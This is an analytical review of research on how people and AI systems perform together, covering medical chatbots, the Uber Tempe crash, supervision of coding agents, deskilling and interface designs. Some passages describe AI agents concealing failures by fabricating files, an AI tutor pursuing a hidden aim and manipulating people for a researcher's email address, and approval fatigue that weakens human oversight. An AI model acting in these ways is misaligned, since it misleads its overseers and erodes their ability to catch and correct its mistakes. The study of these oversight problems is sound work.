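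Changes within a single user's work are useful evidence because fixed differences between people, such as education, can't explain them. But nobody randomly assigned users to take the AI's perspective, so we don't know whether teaching people to do this would help. The estimate for someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero is no benefit from the AI, but the range around it (−0.84 to 0.70) includes both sizable benefit and sizable harm.

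Riedl and Weidmann's results were much better than the Oxford study's. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but they compare against people working alone, so it is augmentation. The tasks may explain much of the difference between the studies' results, since a reasoning problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, while a patient has to decide which of many facts to mention.

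### Will stronger models close the gap by asking better questions?

Bean told the New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. In response to the study, OpenAI said that it had since retired the model tested and that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That figure comes from the company's own data and doesn't show whether the questions were the right ones. The AI news site The Decoder reports that the researchers ran the models without the background instructions that consumer chatbots have, which can strongly affect how a model interacts with users.

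Good questions could recover a lot of what patients leave out. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for doctors to reach the diagnosis they finally accepted in 66 cases. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built by Google researchers to ask for more context. In random order, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rated the new chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued questions about context even when these delayed the answer by several turns. But the ratings don't measure whether the advice was more accurate, and the Oxford users' difficulty in picking out the right suggestions is a reason not to treat ratings as a substitute for measuring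 accuracy.

More recent models don't reliably ask questions before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted patients. One patient wrote that they were throwing up and suspected food poisoning. They revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which makes the vomiting a possible emergency.

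| First reply | No instruction | Instruction to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With no instruction, several of the replies gave advice and asked questions in the same message. The consumer version of ChatGPT did the same when Hua and colleagues gave it the vomiting patient's opening message. It asked about major medical conditions only at the end of a long reply, after listing food-poisoning symptoms and recommending fluids and bland food, so a patient who felt too ill to read that far would have missed the question.

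A short instruction was enough to make the models ask questions before answering, so their tendency to answer first seems easy to change. Getting them to ask the decisive question was harder, since two of the three models still didn't ask the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The demonstration used four invented patients and one run per condition, so it can't show how often real patients would come to harm.

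Better questions from the model also don't prevent failures at the later steps. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. Even when the model asks good questions and answers correctly, the user still has to recognize the right suggestion. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, replacing a weak model with a much stronger one increased people's gains by only six points. One way to avoid the first step is to give the model the facts directly. In the debt-collection experiment, the assistant read the court files itself, and the law students using it did slightly better than the assistant alone.

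Randomized trials will probably be slow to settle this question. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical papers on language models published from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that only 2.5% used a randomized, controlled or prospective design. The randomized trials typically tested models more than a year older than those in other studies, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that had already been discontinued. The Oxford study has the same limitation, since it appeared in February 2026, about 16 months after its last participant finished.

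## What changes when the operator supervises an AI that acts?

A radiologist reading an X-ray with an AI's help has to decide every case. A person supervising a car that steers itself usually has nothing to decide, and if she misses one of its mistakes, the result is the same as if she had approved it.

| | Weighing advice | Supervising an AI that acts |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a judgment | Each new case | Often nothing, until something goes wrong |
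| What happens if the operator does nothing | No decision | The AI's action goes ahead |
| Time to respond | Usually minutes | Sometimes seconds |
| Knowledge of the situation | The operator has just studied the case | The operator may not have followed events |

Human-factors researchers call the last of these situation awareness, a person's perception and understanding of what is happening around her. People maintain this awareness as they work when they control a process themselves, but can easily lose it when they only watch.

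### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Its argument is based on earlier studies, and the main steps are as follows.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator has to do the rest, watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens.
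3. Taking over requires manual and mental skills, which decline without use.
4. Taking over also requires knowledge of the current state of the process, which takes time to build up. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
5. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

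Automation therefore gives operators a task that only someone already in control could do well. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

An alarm can replace some of an operator's monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, in which reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation and a 30,000-foot plunge.

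Bainbridge also identified a problem that practice can't solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check those decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that.

Despite these problems, automation may still make a system better overall. A plant that fails once in ten years with an unprepared operator may well be safer than one that fails every month with a skilled one. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but operators had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went from helping people analyze information to helping them choose an action.

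Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In an invented example, automation works normally in 990 of 1,000 cases and fails in 10. More automation cuts the error rate in normal cases from 5% to 1%, but operators then recover from only 50% of failures instead of 80%. The change prevents about 40 routine errors and adds 3 failed recoveries. It does more harm than good only if a failed recovery is more than about 13 times as harmful as a routine error, which could easily be true in a car.

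### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

The car was a Volvo SUV with experimental driving software that Uber had installed. The software did all the driving along a fixed route. An employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and take over in an emergency. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road at a point with street lighting but no crosswalk.

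| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down toward her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
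| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found it could no longer steer around her, and held off braking without sounding an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough but failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, since its operator training included motorized dummies that moved into the road.

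Uber designed the software to delay braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

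An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, which put the pedestrian within a driver's normal field of view. An operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and less time than that remained when the software recognized an emergency. An operator who saw the pedestrian but waited to see whether the software would brake could therefore have waited too long.

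This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the phone, and she glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came only about 15 minutes after the car entered public roads, so the half-hour limit on attention does not explain her behavior. Her experience with the software may explain more, since she had already completed the route 73 times with the software in control.

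The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that several of Uber's decisions had left the car with too few safeguards:

- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.
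- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. It had simplified the job of recording unusual events, but the remaining operator now had to do that as well as watch the road.
- Uber had cameras that pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.
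- Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no effective measures against complacency.

The Board also faulted Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It noted that the pedestrian had crossed in front of an approaching car and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

### What "operator error" would miss

The operator broke a rule she knew about, and the crash would probably not have happened if she had been watching. But any replacement would have had the same monotonous job in a car with the same missing safeguards, so a verdict of operator error is misleading if it suggests that the remedy is a better operator. Uber seldom checked whether operators followed its phone policy, yet it identified 18 who had broken it in the 11 months to February 2018.

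Replacing her with a driver who watched the road might not have been enough either. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. Trent Victor and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2018, found that these drivers had been looking at the object. They crashed because they expected the car to avoid hitting it.

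The verdict would also leave out changes that could have prevented the crash even if the operator had behaved no better. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system on, removed the one-second delay and made the software remember an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

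Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had become complacent too. It removed the second operator partly because testing was going well. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision. The Tempe crash partly fits this description, because the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. But the term shouldn't excuse the operator for watching television at the wheel, and both the operator and the company could have prevented the death.

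### Approving what a software agent does

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent, for example, can edit files and run commands. Many agents ask for permission before certain actions and wait for the operator's decision, so supervising them seems to mean weighing advice again.

The similarity is limited because agents can make many requests, each with a lot of material behind it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person has to pursue her own goal while tracking the agent's plan, its past actions and what each action might lead to. This information is long and scattered, and it arrives faster than she can read it. Users who keep approving requests stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent's summary can't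 always replace a check, because agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by fabricating files.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. We can't tell from this figure alone whether users are rubber-stamping requests or overseeing the agent effectively. Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and the operator catches 70% of the harmful ones. If the operator approves every harmless request, the approval rate is still about 99%.

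| Requests per day | Number |
|---|---|
| All requests | 400 |
| Harmless | 396 |
| Harmful | 4 |
| Harmful and caught | 2.8 |
| Harmful and approved | 1.2 |

The operator approves an average of 1.2 harmful actions a day. If the errors are independent, she approves at least one on about 70% of days. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, almost all of it on harmless requests.

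A perfect operator who refused only harmful requests would approve 99% of them. One who approved 93% would refuse 28 a day and could still miss all four harmful ones. Operators also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the agent's approach. To judge oversight, a company would need to know how many of the harmful requests operators refuse, which the approval rate doesn't show.

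Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with long experience let the agent run without approving actions individually in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and intervene only when something needs correction. That may use attention efficiently, but it also moves people toward the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought they did badly. More interruptions would be reassuring if they stopped harmful actions, but the rate doesn't measure that. Some of the increase may come from the change in strategy itself, since a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. New and experienced users may also differ because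 people who dislike working with agents stop using them before they gain experience.

### Code review as the bottleneck

Software companies usually check an agent's work again after it has finished. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. Agents can write changes much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use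 had not changed.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company got close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also had unusually favorable conditions, including unlimited access to AI tools.

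The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment. If total pull requests also doubled, the number with no human review rose from 11 to 64 for every 100 pull requests the company originally handled.

The rates at which developers reversed changes or fixed them after merging did not rise. But with twice as many changes, a constant rate still means about twice as many reversals and fixes. The rates also count only problems that someone has found, and a security flaw or a confusing design may take years to cause trouble. Reviewers learn how the product works by reading colleagues' code, and the rates don't measure the loss of that knowledge. They are therefore weak evidence that the lost human review had added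 little, or that automated review had replaced it well.

Telemetry from the software company Faros AI shows a similar pattern across more than 10,000 developers. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. Faros sells tools for measuring software teams, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from other teams in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the study by He and colleagues.

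Developers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that regards human review as the obstacle to faster development, and another that wants people involved and accountable at every step. The company StrongDM applies an extreme form of the first view and instructs its agents that humans must not review code. Amazon, by contrast, reportedly requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This puts more experienced people in charge of the check, but adds to their workload when the volume of code to review is already growing.

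### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires, which is a stronger claim than saying that reviewers have too much to do. They summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's reasoning about factories to language models.

An agent's developers can't test every sequence of actions it might take, so they rely on people to catch mistakes as it works. People cope with the amount they have to check by taking shortcuts. For example, experienced programmers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep their knowledge fresh, so they become less able to notice when a shortcut has failed.

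The paper then describes a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including their approvals. If tired users readily approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may favor such summaries even if no developer intends it. These summaries make careful checking less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less informative.

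The concern is plausible, but the paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and it calls the loop "potential". Its evidence also doesn't fully support its slogan. Much of the research it cites is about people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised an agent. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They may have been making less effort at the time, and the finding doesn't establish that they lost an ability.

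Mitchell and her co-authors respond to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Marvin's workers and the quiz teams did learn when to trust an AI, but they had quick feedback. Someone who approves a harmful command may see no sign of damage for weeks. Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more often, which could be adaptation, but this hasn't been linked to better detection of harmful actions.

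Another objection is that better explanations and records of agents' actions will solve the problem. The paper partly accepts this, but says that users rarely study such material closely and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. This seems right, but an interface that makes each check quicker would still reduce the fatigue, so the disagreement is mainly about how much tools can achieve without changes to working hours and responsibilities.

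The last objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need little supervision. The paper argues that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can reward the agreeable, confident style that discourages scrutiny. But the objection has some force even if agents remain imperfect. In the earlier example, if the share of harmful requests fell from 1% to 0.1%, an operator who approved everything would let through 0.4 harmful requests a day, fewer than the 1.2 that a fairly careful operator misses now.

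That gain could disappear if people used the more reliable agent for more work. At 4,000 requests a day, if 0.1% are harmful, there are again four harmful requests. If the operator had grown used to the agent and caught only 20% of the harmful requests, she would miss 3.2 a day. The result also depends on severity, since one deleted database can do more harm than a hundred badly written files.

### Skill loss

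The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

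Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterward. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The before-and-after design makes it harder to tell what caused the drop. The patients were different in the two periods, and no comparable group of doctors went without the AI throughout. The centers also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Adjusting for patients' age and sex can't correct for this.

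Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have become used to waiting for the highlights and searched less thoroughly without them. If so, their old search habits might return after a few days of unaided work, without the retraining that a lost skill would need. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not follow the doctors through a longer period without AI.

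In a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake, sometimes with a chatbot's help. Cramer reports in *AI's impact on cognitive ability* that they were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, but that relying on it left them less capable on their own by the end. Fatigue or harder items could also lower their scores, so whether the chatbot caused the decline depends on how people would have done over the same four weeks without it.

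A randomized experiment provides clearer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The assistant did not make them significantly faster at the tasks. People who used it to ask about concepts generally did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

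Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted a single session and measured how much people learned, not whether they lost skills they already had. It bears on Bainbridge's worry that the first supervisors of an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors could not. Today's senior developers learned to program before agents could do it for them. The gap between the experiment's groups was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), a skill developers need to check an agent's work.

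## Which changes to design and procedure improve joint performance?

If operators check an AI's outputs too little, one remedy is to make them think before they accept one. Hospitals already use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt snap judgments. Such procedures are called cognitive forcing, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI tools in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely weigh each explanation an AI gives, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of its competence.

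In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

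| Picking the ingredient | No AI | AI, ordinary versions | AI, forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions lowered participants' accuracy by 41 percentage points in the ordinary versions, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. But overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the recovery should have raised overall accuracy by about five points. The published averages therefore imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people reject more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

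Participants rated the forcing versions as significantly more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing on the full task. When the AI was wrong, their success at choosing both the ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. On the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts.

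### Judging first while the AI gets worse

The AI in that experiment had a constant error rate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing with an AI that became less accurate during the task. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The others gave their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

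Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block on, participants were more accurate than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors. But they were less accurate than the judge-first group had been before seeing the AI's verdicts, so they would have done better without the AI.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Since there were only two possible answers, the group that judged first ended up agreeing with the AI on almost half the recordings. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that judging first protects operators from a failing tool.

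Only 12.5% of participants reported the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked whether anything had changed. Schlicker and her co-authors tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, participants became less confident in their initial verdicts, although the verdicts did not become less accurate.

Some switching was reasonable because participants had read that the AI was highly accurate. Their frequent disagreement with it was the warning sign. Someone who is right 80% of the time would disagree on about 22% of recordings with an AI that is 96% accurate and errs independently, but on 80% with an AI that is always wrong. A program could count these disagreements and alert the hospital, but only if operators record their own answers before seeing the AI's. Judging first may therefore help whoever monitors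 the AI more than it helps the operator.

The researchers list several limits. The experiment took place in a laboratory, without a patient or other clinical information, and the AI's reliability fell quickly and in a fixed order. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so the results can't separate the effects of the mismatch and the AI's errors. Real malfunctions may be harder to notice. The researchers also point out that making an independent judgment first might preserve diagnostic skill but take extra time, which their experiment did not measure.

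### Who should go first?

Having the operator judge first can also undermine the AI's contribution if the AI sees the operator's answer. In the trial of set procedures with GPT-4, Everett and colleagues compared the physician's three initial diagnoses with the model's analysis in 58 cases. The model's analysis included all three diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, but in only 3% of those where the model went first. The model sometimes repeated physicians' diagnoses despite instructions to disregard them, so a physician who took the repetition for an independent opinion would count the same evidence twice.

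The software might avoid this problem by having the model analyze the case before it receives the physician's answer, and by revealing neither analysis until both are complete. This change would be easy to make, but the trial did not test it.

Overall scores were similar whether the physician or the model went first, but physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model went first (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). They also took 631 seconds per case instead of 688, though this difference could be chance. When physicians went first, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of those gains may have come from taking a second look, because the study had no comparison group that revised its answers without the model.

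GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than unaided physicians, which may explain why having the model go second brought no benefit in this trial. A procedure that drew physicians toward the model's answers would tend to raise their scores. An operator who is more accurate than her tool has more to lose from seeing its answer first. The researchers regard the trial as exploratory.

### Two answers, or part of the question

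Designers can also change what the operator sees. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of assistance on 122 questions for which GPT-5-mini had unusually low confidence. Some questions tested scientific knowledge or reading comprehension, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The participants were members of the public who had experience evaluating AI outputs.

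In one version, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Seeing two answers might remind the operator that the model could be wrong and let her compare them. In the other version, called subtask delegation, the model split each question into parts and answered them. Participants had to answer only the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

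| Share of answers that were right | Unaided people | Two answers shown | Subtasks delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 28% | 38% | 26% |
| Questions the model got right | 43% | 61% | 36% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 19% | 25% | 21% |

Showing two answers helped mainly when the model was right. Participants adopted one of its suggestions 77% of the time when its own answer was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

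Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but the 61% figure overstates the harm. Participants still answered correctly in 22% of those cases, presumably because one of the two suggestions was correct. Seeing two suggestions did not help participants catch the model's errors, but it doesn't appear to have caused more errors overall, since participants did no worse on these questions than people without help.

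Subtask delegation did not produce the same lopsided benefit, but it did not improve accuracy either. It's unclear why the lopsidedness disappeared. The paper attributes this to participants answering the parts without seeing the model's answers, yet it describes an interface that showed the model's answer beside each part.

The method seemed to suit questions that divide naturally into parts. Accuracy rose from 32% to 49% on questions that required looking up facts and from 35% to 54% on reading comprehension, though these results come from only 20 and 16 questions. Accuracy fell to zero on the 17 questions about deception. The model had broken down the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of its questions addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would have scored higher on a yes-or-no question, so the failure probably came from how the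 model split and recombined the task, not from people's judgment.

### Allocating cases by confidence

With allocation by case, the AI makes the decision in cases where it is reliable and passes the rest to a person, who doesn't have to see the AI's answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when groups of people outperform their members, it is often because they divide the work in complementary ways.

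Compared with using the AI alone, the gain is:

Gain = share of cases passed on × (person's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

The person can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result, as long as she does better than the AI on the cases she receives. In the following invented example, the AI is 90% accurate, the person is 85% accurate, and the AI passes her the 20% of cases where its confidence is lowest.

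| AI's confidence | AI's accuracy on the cases passed on | Person's accuracy on them | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low where it tends to be wrong | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Unrelated to whether it is right | 90% | 85% | 89% |

If the AI's confidence doesn't predict whether it is right, the AI passes a random selection of cases to the operator, including many that it would have got right. It also keeps many cases that it gets wrong, and nobody reviews those.

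Xu's team tested several rules of this kind on 952 questions. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have reached about 78%. The best rule tested reached 69.3%, which is about four more right answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

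The formula shows why the rules achieved so little. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 38% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 35% of the time, so passing all of those questions to the participants would have lowered the score slightly. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

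Hemmer's image-classification experiment used a better rule for passing cases to people, because the model estimated the person's chance of being right as well as its own. Passing on a case where the AI has low confidence makes sense only if a person is likely to do better.

The type of task may sometimes be a more useful guide than confidence for deciding whether a person or a model should handle it. In transcripts where an AI tutor pursued a hidden aim, people noticed social manipulation that the model missed, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, and the model detected technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. A hospital or company could use a pattern like this to divide work, but this one comes from only a few transcripts. Such patterns can also be temporary. People beat the model on some simple factual questions, probably because they could search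 the web and the model could not. Giving the model a search tool could remove that advantage.

Allocation also leaves the operator with mostly hard cases, which take more effort, and gives her less practice on ordinary ones. If the AI starts to fail on the cases it handles alone, she may not find out.

### An AI that agrees enough to be trusted

An AI is useful when it corrects the operator, but an operator who often sees it contradict her may stop following its advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) presents a simple model of this tension, in which the operator keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases on which it agrees with her.

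In the following invented example, the operator gets half of her unsure cases right without help.

| AI | Agrees with her when she is confident | Its accuracy when she is unsure | Her accuracy on unsure cases with its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but disagreeable | 60% | 90% | 74% |
| Agreeable but less useful | 90% | 70% | 68% |
| One of each, switching between cases | 90% | 90% | 86% |

With the disagreeable AI, she follows the output in 60% of her unsure cases and relies on herself in the other 40%, which gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. Switching lets her see the agreeable AI's output when she is confident and the more useful AI's output when she is unsure.

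The paper's adaptive ensemble combines two models, one trained to reproduce people's answers on cases where they are confident and the other trained to be right on cases where they are unsure. Software can't observe an operator's confidence directly, so for each case the ensemble shows the output of whichever model is more confident.

The tests of the ensemble used pictures of everyday objects, which people recognize easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. The operators were simulated from statistics on real people's answers in a pilot study.

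| AI | AI alone | Simulated person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Single model trained for joint performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated people scored 65.1% alone and ten points higher with the ensemble's advice, but that was still 7.5 points below the 82.6% the ensemble scored without them. The ensemble was also almost 13 points more accurate than the standard model, so at least some of its advantage as an adviser may come from its accuracy. The comparison can't show how much comes from being trusted. The researchers had stopped training the individual models early, at roughly human accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution.

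An AI trained to agree with a confident operator will also endorse her confident mistakes. In the researchers' model this does no harm, because she would have kept her answer anyway. But people treat agreement as evidence, as the quiz teams did, so an experiment with real operators would need to measure whether the ensemble makes them more certain of their errors.

### Training on known failures

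Training can teach an operator to recognize some of the cases she should judge herself. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and 60 of its 100 errors are in a group of 150 cases she can learn to recognize, such as marks beside a rib. The AI gets only 90 of those 150 right. If she judges them herself with 80% accuracy, she gets 120 right, and the total rises from 900 to 930. A general warning that the AI is wrong 10% of the time would not help her identify which cases to take over.

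Training about an AI's errors goes out of date when an update changes those errors, as does a mental model learned from experience. Whoever updates the AI therefore has to update the training too.

In the Marvin experiments, people learned a simple pattern of failure from their own losses, not from a course. General instruction may help less. The 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI literacy still reasoned worse when a language model's suggestions contained errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on clinical diagnosis in which prompting doctors as they made a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases in advance. Training on a particular tool's failures could still help, because it gives operators more specific information.

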